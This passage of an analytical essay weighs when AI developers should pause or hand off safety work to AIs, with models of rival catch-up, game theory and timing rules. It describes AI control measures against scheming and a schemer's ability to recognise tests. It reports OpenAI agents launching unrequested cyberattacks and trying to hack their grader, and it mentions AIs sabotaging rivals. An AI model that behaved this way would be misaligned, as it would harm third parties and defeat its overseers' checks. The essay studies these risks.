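Ho and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Repeating the calculation for both ends of that range gives very different answers.

| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
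|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

The table assumes that the rival gets no more chips. With a halving time of eight months, a rival that started at 10% would catch up in 27 months, or in 16 if it also doubled its computing power every year. Chip controls can therefore greatly extend how long a pause could last, even if they don't slow research on algorithms.

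A rival whose algorithms were six months behind would take about six months longer to reach the leader's level. But if it stole the leader's model, it would catch up at once, however few chips it had. A company that pauses at a high level of capability therefore has to protect its model from theft for the whole pause.

Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. If this doubled the halving time to 16 months, a rival with 10% of the computing power would need 53 months to catch up. Such a slowdown is likely mainly when a pause covers many developers. If one company stops alone, its rivals keep their researchers and chips, and lose only what they would have learned from its new models.

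Automated research, however, could help rivals catch up sooner. Carlsmith notes that AIs might improve algorithms faster than people have so far. If they tripled the pace, the rival with 10% would catch up in about nine months. A leader that waited until AIs could do most AI research would have better help with safety, but its rivals might soon have similar AIs and close the gap faster than the historical figures suggest.

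A rival that matched the leader's best model with a tenth of the chips could probably run far fewer copies of it, and so do less research and cause less damage in the same time. This gives the leader some room to respond, by ending its pause or by asking its government to step in.

The calculation also applies to pauses that several governments agree on, since someone might secretly break the agreement. Governments can watch for large data centres, and the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Research on algorithms is much easier to hide. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective way to verify compliance and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret weapons programme. Even governments that wished nobody would do such research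 might do it themselves, because each would expect the others to.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could limit computing power well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. He doubts this would work for decades, but he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research.

### Would each side wait if the other did?

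People often describe the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer that neither did. If the AI race works this way, a country that holds back just gives up its lead, and only an enforceable agreement can help.

Carlsmith, drawing on earlier work by the researcher Katja Grace, thinks the situation may be more like a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other will too, but a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone.

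Carlsmith's two-country example shows how this could happen with AI. Each country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. He doesn't say how much the countries care about who wins, so suppose that each values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared outcome at 75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the following payoffs for one country:

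| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| It rushes | 50 | 35 |

The country should rush if its rival rushes, since 35 is more than 20. If the rival holds back, the country should too, because rushing would improve its position in the world but raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. With these values, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will.

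The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the countries care a great deal about winning. Suppose each country values a shared outcome halfway between its own victory and its rival's. It would then hold back if its rival did, unless it valued the rival's victory at less than about 11% of its own. Some leaders may value it that little, particularly if they expect the winner to end their country's independence. A leader who cared about citizens' lives as well as national power probably would not.

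A race could also be so dangerous that it made sense to hold back whatever the other side did. Carlsmith points out that two rushed projects can fail in different ways, so a second one may add to the danger from the first. If the chance of extinction were 80% when both countries rushed, each country's payoff from joining the race would fall to 15, below the 20 it would get by holding back.

In Carlsmith's example, each country thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, and they can't both be right. If the two projects were equally dangerous, being first would not lower the risk of extinction, and the only remaining reason to rush would be to win. An outside body that could compare the two projects' safety might therefore weaken the case for racing, even without the power to stop anyone.

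Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter in favour of restraint. A government that doesn't believe in the risk will rush anyway, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. Governments that are concerned may rush too. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China racing to build more powerful models even as they voice worries about them. We would expect this in a stag hunt where neither side trusts the other, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, or if neither government is very worried.

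The difference matters because expectations can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. If officials in each country say that the other will obviously race, both countries have reason to race. If they make their activities more visible, for instance by letting inspectors into large data centres, the other side may become confident enough to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same openness would achieve nothing without some penalty for racing.

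### The argument for early handoff

Suppose there is no agreement, and a careful company is a few months ahead of a reckless one. The careful company could use nearly all of that time for human-led safety work before it hands off. Some people who worry about misalignment think it should hand off sooner, and to weaker AIs, than seems cautious.

They first argue that humans can't do the necessary work in time. The company has to make its own AIs safe, help protect the world from its rival's, and perhaps deal with attacks by terrorists or foreign governments. Much of this is difficult strategic and philosophical work, which people can't easily check. Suppose the work would take today's researchers 25 to 125 years and the rival is three months from AIs that could rapidly improve themselves. The work would then have to go 100 to 500 times faster than people can do it.

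AIs might reach that speed if they each thought 50 times as fast as a person and the company ran enough of them to speed up the work another tenfold. They couldn't if they had to wait for people to understand and approve each step. Supporters of early handoff doubt that better oversight methods would solve this, because checking such work properly can take almost as long as doing it. They expect close oversight to allow perhaps a tenfold gain in speed, which would be far too little.

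Second, Greenblatt and Stastny argue that the company should hand off to the weakest AIs that can do the job, because these are probably the least likely to be schemers. They think waiting for stronger, faster AIs would save little time. If people need several months to prepare a safe handoff, that preparation takes up most of the schedule whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times as fast as humans. Weaker AIs would also do less damage if someone stole them.

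Waiting can leave a company with worse choices. Suppose it has six months and its present AIs would need two months to deal with the outside threats. If it spends five months on testing, those AIs no longer have enough time. The company then has to train stronger AIs that can do the work faster, and the training uses up part of the last month. It ends up handing off to more dangerous systems that it has barely tested. It could have avoided this by handing off to the weaker AIs after four months.

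How much time the AIs need therefore matters a lot. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively give well-prepared AIs more than a 90% chance of success with about a month's lead, partly because the AIs could gain more time after the handoff. They could negotiate with rivals, campaign for new laws, or share safety methods that made other developers behave more sensibly. They would not need all the time at the start, as long as they kept gaining it at least as fast as they used it.

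This estimate also supports waiting for most of the lead. If well-prepared AIs need only a month, a company with a six-month lead can spend five months preparing them. Suppose five months of preparation would make a good start 65% likely, one month would make it 40% likely, and every bad start would end in disaster. Handing off with a month to spare would succeed about 59% of the time. Handing off after the first month would succeed at most 40% of the time, however well the AIs used the remaining five. An earlier handoff is better only if the later months of preparation add little, or if the AIs need much more than a month.

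Nobody knows which of these is true. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that developers will have to guess how to divide their lead between preparing the handoff and leaving time for the AIs.

### Would AIs in charge slow things down?

AIs in charge might decide within weeks to slow progress down, because they too would consider its speed dangerous. If so, a handoff might be a way to get a pause, and the two options would be less opposed than they seem.

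The human leaders were presumably frightened too, but they failed to slow down. If AIs thought many times faster than people, they might succeed partly because they could work out in a few weeks a detailed agreement that human diplomats might need years to draft.

Even misaligned AIs would have some reason for caution, because they might fail to pass on their aims to more capable successors. But they would also have a reason to go faster, since they would want to become powerful before anyone discovered them. A slowdown after a handoff would be some evidence that the AIs were well-meaning, though scheming AIs might also slow down for a while to gain trust.

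The leading company's AIs would not control its rivals, so if a reckless rival refused to stop, the AIs would face much the same choice as the humans before them. Greenblatt and Stastny think that dealing with outside threats will by default require AIs to stay ahead of rivals in capabilities, industry and military power, either by slowing them down or by advancing faster themselves. They mention sabotaging foreign projects as one way for AIs to gain time. An AI that tried this could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Some people hope that the threat of sabotage could restrain countries' AI development, but Carlsmith finds that arrangement dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend against sabotage.

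AIs may be able to help with a slowdown without being in charge. If people in many companies and governments asked well-informed AIs for advice and the AIs told them to slow down and coordinate, this might help bring about an agreement while humans still made the decisions. AIs could also draft the treaty and design the inspections as advisers. Handing over the decision would add something only if humans would otherwise ignore good advice or take too long to act on it. A slowdown arranged after handoff would also come after the step that may be irreversible, so it would not reduce the danger that the AIs are schemers.

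### Why a careful developer might still wait

A rival may catch up late or never, though the argument for early handoff treats its arrival as a deadline. It may run out of chips or money, fail to make its methods work, or find its own AI alarming enough to stop. Z.ai's delayed model is a small example of a rival falling behind schedule. Governments might also intervene, or competitors might agree to a pause after seeing clear evidence of danger. Carlsmith thinks people dismiss such responses too quickly because they judge by the present political climate, which could shift a lot as AI begins to transform daily life.

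A failed early handoff would remove these chances. Suppose a company could hand off now with a 40% risk of catastrophe. If it waits, there is a 70% chance that its rival reaches the same point in six months with a 50% risk, and a 30% chance that the rival stumbles or agrees to stop, which would let the company prepare properly and hand off at a risk of 10%. Waiting carries a total risk of 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, so it is slightly safer than handing off now, though it would be riskier if the rival were certain to catch up. The company should also prefer a catastrophe that might come in six months to an equally likely one next month, because more can happen in six months to prevent it.

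These chances have to be fairly large to change the decision. With the same numbers, a 20% chance that the rival stops would give a total risk of 42%, so handing off now would still be better. A company therefore has to estimate how large these chances are and how much it could increase them, for example by showing governments what its tests had found.

The argument also assumes that the company in the lead is the careful one, with good intentions and a realistic view of the danger. Every developer can say this about itself, and most of them probably believe it. Suppose three companies are equally careful, with a true risk of 25% each, but each puts its own risk at 20% and the others' at 30%. Each will see a reason to be first and will shorten its safety work to stay ahead, so the risk will rise for all three even though none of them was reckless to begin with.

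Executives have other motives for reaching the same conclusion, including profit and the power that comes from controlling the most advanced AI. Outsiders should therefore be suspicious when a company says it has to hand off early because of its competitors. They could ask for evidence that the rivals are more dangerous, and for an independent body to check the company's safety work. Comparisons like CAISI's are a start, but they mostly measure capabilities and safeguards against misuse, and a decision about handoff would require much more evidence about misalignment.

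What the company does with its most capable models also helps show whether it takes the argument for early handoff seriously. A company that did would stop increasing capabilities once its AIs were barely able to take over safety research, and spend the rest of its lead making sure they were fit to do so. Greenblatt and Stastny fear that developers will instead keep building stronger AIs, possibly using safety as an excuse, and put off preparing for a handoff because handing off sounds more frightening.

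## How much safety a delay buys, and when to stop waiting

The calculations about nuclear war, ordinary deaths and reckless rivals each compare a harm from waiting with the same benefit, a safer handoff. That benefit depends on r, the proportional rate at which handoff risk falls each year. If the risk starts at 20%, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 5 percentage points when r is 0.3, but by only about 1 when r is 0.05.

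Nobody has measured r. Greenblatt estimates the risk of takeover at 7% for a world that takes about ten years and 75% for one that makes almost no effort. These estimates would imply an r of about 0.24 if time were the only difference between the two worlds, but the worlds differ in other ways too, so the effect of time alone is probably smaller.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AIs speed up the safety research.

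Part of this disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Suppose the risk is 50% and halves every two years, so that r is about 0.35. Waiting two years would cut the risk to 25%, but cutting it to 1% would take about eleven years.

### Before and after the system exists

A constant r simplifies calculation but is probably wrong. Bostrom therefore extends his basic model of launch timing by dividing the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system capable enough to launch. Phase 2 is any further time they choose to wait before launching it.

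| Period | How long it lasts | How fast the risk falls | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Until the system exists | Moderately | Researchers have only weaker systems and theory to work with |
| Phase 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast | They can examine the real system and try out safeguards on it |
| Phase 2b | About a year | Fast | The easiest improvements are gone, but advanced AI helps with the rest |
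| Phase 2c | Several years | About as fast as in Phase 1 | The remaining problems are harder |
| Phase 2d | Indefinitely | Very slowly | Only fundamental research is left |

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the decision. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists, then falls to 12% in three months and to 6% over the following year. After that, it falls by 10% of its remaining value each year for four years, and then by 1% a year. A planner who worries only about a background risk of 0.1% a year should wait five and a quarter years, until safety progress slows to about 0.04 percentage points a year. Someone who counts the deaths of existing people, at 0.75% a year, should stop after 15 months, because another year would remove 0.6 points of risk but lose about 0.7% of the benefit. Both would wait for the first 14 points of improvement and disagree only about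 the next two.

Bostrom's calculations are based on the interests of existing people and discount the future by 3% a year. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause in Phase 2 lasts between a few months and a few years. If the planner can also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, the best strategy is often to shorten it and pause in Phase 2, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A month of safety research achieves less in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, while people die at the same rate in both.

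The result doesn't depend much on the death rate. If medicine gave everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years without superintelligence, the best pause would lengthen, though not dramatically at that discount rate, because most of the safety gains come early. Doubling the death rate would shorten the pause modestly.

This conclusion depends on a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. The model also puts all the danger of an AI takeover at the moment of launch. A system capable enough to launch might already be dangerous while staff are running it on the company's own computers to study it. If so, developers would face some of the handoff risk during the pause that is supposed to reduce it.

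### Letting evidence decide

Safety research can make a system safer and can also show how safe it already is. A single rate r combines these two effects. Bostrom separates them in a further model where developers don't know how dangerous their system is and learn about it from tests.

At the start of Phase 2, the chance that launching the system would be catastrophic is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developers consider each equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk at the rates in the table. Researchers run a test each time the work cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails the test equals its current risk, so a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing.

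The developers' initial estimate is the average of the seven values, which is 50%. Leaving aside the safety work done between tests, one pass lowers the estimate to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. A second consecutive pass lowers it to 12%, and a third to 9%. The tests are good at exposing terrible systems but poor at finer distinctions. A system with a 10% risk passes three tests in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 51% of the time.

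The best policy in this model is not a fixed launch date but a rule for whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of test results. Bostrom finds it by treating the problem as a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard method for decisions in which the true state is hidden. Under this policy, developers usually launch within a year or two if the system was fairly safe to begin with. If it was very dangerous, it keeps failing tests and they wait longer. They launch earlier in some cases, and at a lower risk in others, than they would without tests.

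The gain in expected value looks small, which Bostrom attributes partly to the model's tests being rare and insensitive. Real tests could be more useful because they can also show researchers what to fix.

The model is too optimistic about scheming, though. It assumes that a dangerous system tends to fail tests and that each test is a new chance for it to fail. A schemer that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next, so the developers might learn little more from ten passes than from one.

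### The case for pausing earlier

Bostrom's results support pausing late, once the system exists. Several people who follow AI closely now want a much earlier pause, mainly because they doubt that developers will manage to stop at the right moment.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If capabilities improve that quickly, a company that plans to stop at a particular level could pass it while its managers are still debating the test results.

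*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

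The risk of theft is another reason to stop sooner. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can fully automate AI research, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. A pause that began after the theft would leave the system with a rival that had not agreed to pause.

An early pause would also leave time for diplomacy. Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

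Current models offer researchers plenty to study. The usual objection to a delay is that researchers can't learn much from systems that are too weak, and Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when people first called for a pause. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and Amodei compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In a recent incident, however, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

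If Amodei is right, researchers can already make some of the progress that Bostrom places in Phase 2. The amount depends on how closely the faults of current models resemble those of the system that would receive the handoff. Both may well pursue high scores recklessly. If scheming only becomes common in more capable systems, it is harder to study early, and a long pause at today's level would mostly postpone that work.

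A late pause would still be more productive than an early one if developers could be relied on to stop in time and protect what they had built, but the forecasts for 2027 make that hard to believe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nonetheless calls pausing infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that its benefits are great. He wants companies to slow down instead.

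### How well AI does research

The argument for pausing late also assumes that more capable AIs will do much of the safety research. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

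This figure covers progress in capabilities, much of which researchers can check by running an experiment and looking at the score. *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), explores what would happen if AIs were slower to develop judgement about things that are hard to check. One kind of research judgement it describes is whether an improvement found in a small experiment will also work at full scale, which researchers find out fairly soon. Another is whether the score measures what people want, which may become clear only after long use.

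In this model, if both kinds of judgement improve at the same speed, AIs surpass top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If judgement about what the score means improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, so the post shows only how much the forecast depends on that rate.

The distinction matters for safety because the central question in alignment is whether good behaviour on a test reflects good aims. Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. If 80% of capabilities research is checkable but only 40% of alignment research is, capabilities research will go 3.6 times as fast and alignment research 1.6 times as fast. Capabilities would then pull further ahead even though AI had helped with safety.

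The alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reflects the same concern. It treats open-ended conceptual research as the ability an AI is most likely to lack among those it would need for a handoff. One suggested test is whether AIs can rediscover results that researchers have kept out of their training data. Another is to have experts grade AIs' work in fields the experts know well. Attempts to hack a grader, like those of the OpenAI agents, suggest that the experts would have to grade very carefully, because an AI that pursues a high score more than a correct answer will produce alignment research that looks better than it is.

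So r probably won't rise in step with AI's general research ability. More AI labour would be available during a pause at a high level of capability, but human researchers would have to judge much of the output, and they wouldn't work any faster.

### A delay of ten years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a long delay. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

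Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the plan. The two governments first take joint control of the AI chip supply, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans.

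During this pause, very large numbers of AIs work on alignment. They may not be trustworthy, so the plan relies on control. The AIs run in guarded data centres with connections too slow for them to copy themselves out, and AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do. Researchers also create some misaligned AIs on purpose, under strict conditions, to see how they behave. The first goal is to get AIs that do honest alignment research. Researchers can then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem.

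Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they hand over the powers the plan treats as most dangerous, such as control of nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders keep making policy. The handover doesn't commit anyone to building superintelligence immediately. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of doing it safely, people could wait, since most of the reasons to hurry would be gone.

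The plan does not call for a fifty-year delay because waiting has its own risks. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build something decisive with them, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university could train a dangerous AI. Other catastrophes could also strike during the delay.

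The plan would probably reduce what people forgo while they wait, because they could use AIs as capable as top human experts for medicine and business years before superintelligence. If those AIs cured diseases and made economies grow as fast as the scenario supposes, ordinary deaths would be a weaker argument against the delay. That assumption is optimistic, because people would not yet trust these AIs and would be keeping them under guard.

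Some readers of *AI 2040* thought ten years was too short. One wanted decades, so that people could first become more intelligent through biological enhancement. One author replied that raising most people's intelligence would take at least 30 years, but agreed that the longer delay was a serious proposal and might be better. Another reader feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres fail. The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms, but it doesn't forbid researchers to share what they learn.

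The scenario's starting date already looks too late. If AI can automate its own research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, governments would have to reach an agreement sooner than in the scenario and keep to it for longer to reach 2040.

### Where a company with less time would pause

The alignment roadmap covers a less fortunate case, in which a responsible company is between one and twelve months ahead. In its plan, the company keeps improving its AIs until they are just capable enough to take over safety research and strategy, and then pauses. By then the AIs can greatly speed up safety work, and researchers can study the same system that will receive the handoff. Making the AIs more capable would add less, since humans would have to slow them down anyway to understand what they were doing.

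During the pause, the company works on scheming first. It builds AIs with known faults that resemble scheming, tests ways to detect and remove those faults, and hopes the methods that succeed will also work on AIs whose aims nobody knows. If it can rule out scheming, ordinary tests of behaviour become informative, and researchers can use some tests to improve the AIs and hold back others to check that the improvement is real.

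The roadmap allows exceptions to its usual stopping point. If the company's lead is long enough, it can pause earlier and still have time for a second pause at the usual point. It might also consider pausing early if its control methods won't work on AIs at that level. But according to the roadmap, accepting some danger of losing control on the way probably lowers the overall risk, because it leaves more time to make the handoff safe. If the company's security is so bad that rivals advance mainly by stealing its work, slowing down early barely reduces its lead, because the rivals slow down too. A company might go beyond the usual stopping point if it had a reliable way to prevent scheming in stronger AIs.

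None of this would make the handoff safe. According to the roadmap, even if the company follows it, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. A delay of a few months at the best possible stopping point may therefore still leave a very high risk.

### A delay of six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a much smaller part of its work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft before it trained the next generation (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called a six-week delay very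 substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff and AIs can keep finding better algorithms and running smaller experiments during the delay, so the training run starts later but with a better method.

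Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model to improve AI capabilities. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for every company. Lifland expects these waits to have more effect than the pretraining delay, because they recur with every model and so slow the process by which each AI helps build the next.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It finds that companies would lose little by waiting, because their researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

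| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
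| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 10 years for superintelligence |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The ten years in the last row are the scenario's premise, not a model's output. Still, the gap between days and years makes sense because Anthropic postpones one stage of training at one company, while Plan A limits the capabilities of every important developer, tracks nearly all the chips and slows research on algorithms, so the work can't simply continue in another form or place.

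If Anthropic lost only two or three days of progress in six weeks without pretraining, the delay can't have used up much of its research lead, even if its next product comes out later. A company can therefore adopt measures like this more easily than the length of the delay suggests, and outsiders can't judge from that length how much it has given up.

At an r of 0.3 and a risk of 20%, two and a half extra days would remove about 0.04 percentage points of risk. The 126 days from a 60-day wait would remove about 2 points, and ten years would reduce the risk to 1%. This calculation probably misses most of the benefit of Anthropic's delay, which was meant to improve the alignment and security of one particular model. If the six weeks achieved that, they did some good regardless of when dangerous capabilities arrive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that Anthropic was moving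 a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could raise r in a way that delay alone does not.

### One rule for the costs together

The example below extends Binder's rule for background risk to include a rival, using invented numbers to show how the costs interact.

Suppose a developer's handoff risk is p and falls at rate r, and background risk is s a year. A rival whose handoff would carry a risk of q acts first at a yearly rate of h. An h of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance that the rival acts within a year, and an h of 0.5 means about 39%. The developer should keep waiting while

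rp > s(1 − p) + h(q − p).

Without the last term, this is Binder's rule. The last term is the chance of being overtaken, multiplied by how much more dangerous the rival's handoff would be. Solving for p, the developer should stop waiting when its risk has fallen to

p = (s + hq)/(r + s + h).

If its risk is already lower than this, it should hand off at once. The table assumes a starting risk of 20%, a background risk of 0.1% a year and a rival with a risk of 40%.

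| h | r | Risk at which to stop | Length of the wait | Overall chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 13.7 years | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.6% | 8.4 years | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% | 2.2 years | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 25% | None | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 27% | None | 80% |

Once a rival is close, background risk hardly matters. With h at 0.1, the rival adds forty times as much to the numerator as nuclear war and pandemics do, and waiting is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.1. Slow safety research has the same effect as a fast rival, as the last two rows show.

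The rival's caution matters almost as much as its speed. If the leader could cut the rival's risk from 40% to 10% by sharing its safety methods, the best wait at h = 0.1 would grow from 2.2 years to 6.6.

Someone who counts the deaths of existing people can roughly account for them by adding the yearly death rate to s. Adding 0.75% a year shortens the wait from 2.2 years to 1.7 when h is 0.1, and from 8.4 years to 5.4 when h is 0.01.

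The rule only compares dates for a handoff, so it can't show when it would be better never to hand off. Under the rule, a developer facing an h of 0.5 and a rival whose risk is 90% should hand off at a risk of 56%. That may be the least bad date, but two developers in this position have good reason to seek an agreement. An agreement would lower h, which the rule treats as fixed.

The rule also treats handoff as a single event. Developers who hand off one task at a time take on some of the risk early and learn from each step, and in Plan A people give AIs control of nuclear weapons long before they have to let them settle everything else. The rule also assumes a constant r, which leaves out Bostrom's phases. If safety progress is slow now but about to speed up because researchers have just gained access to the real system, a developer who applied the rule to the current rate would hand off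 just before the most useful part of the wait.

Misjudging r in either direction can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe. When h is 0.1, a developer that believes r is 0.3 and waits 2.2 years, when r is really 0.05, ends up with a 77.5% chance instead of the 80% it had at the start. A developer that believes r is 0.05 and hands off at once, when r is really 0.3, gets 80% when it could have had almost 84% by waiting. If the two values of r are equally likely, waiting 2.2 years is better than not waiting by less than one percentage point.

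Errors in p may be worse because the developer might never discover them. Suppose half of the initial 20% comes from scheming, and the research does nothing to reduce it. After 2.2 years the developer thinks the risk is 10% when it is 15%. Had it known, it would have handed off under the rule after about ten months, at a risk of nearly 18%, because further waiting was achieving so little. Changing the handoff date makes only a small difference here. The developer would gain much more from research that could detect scheming.
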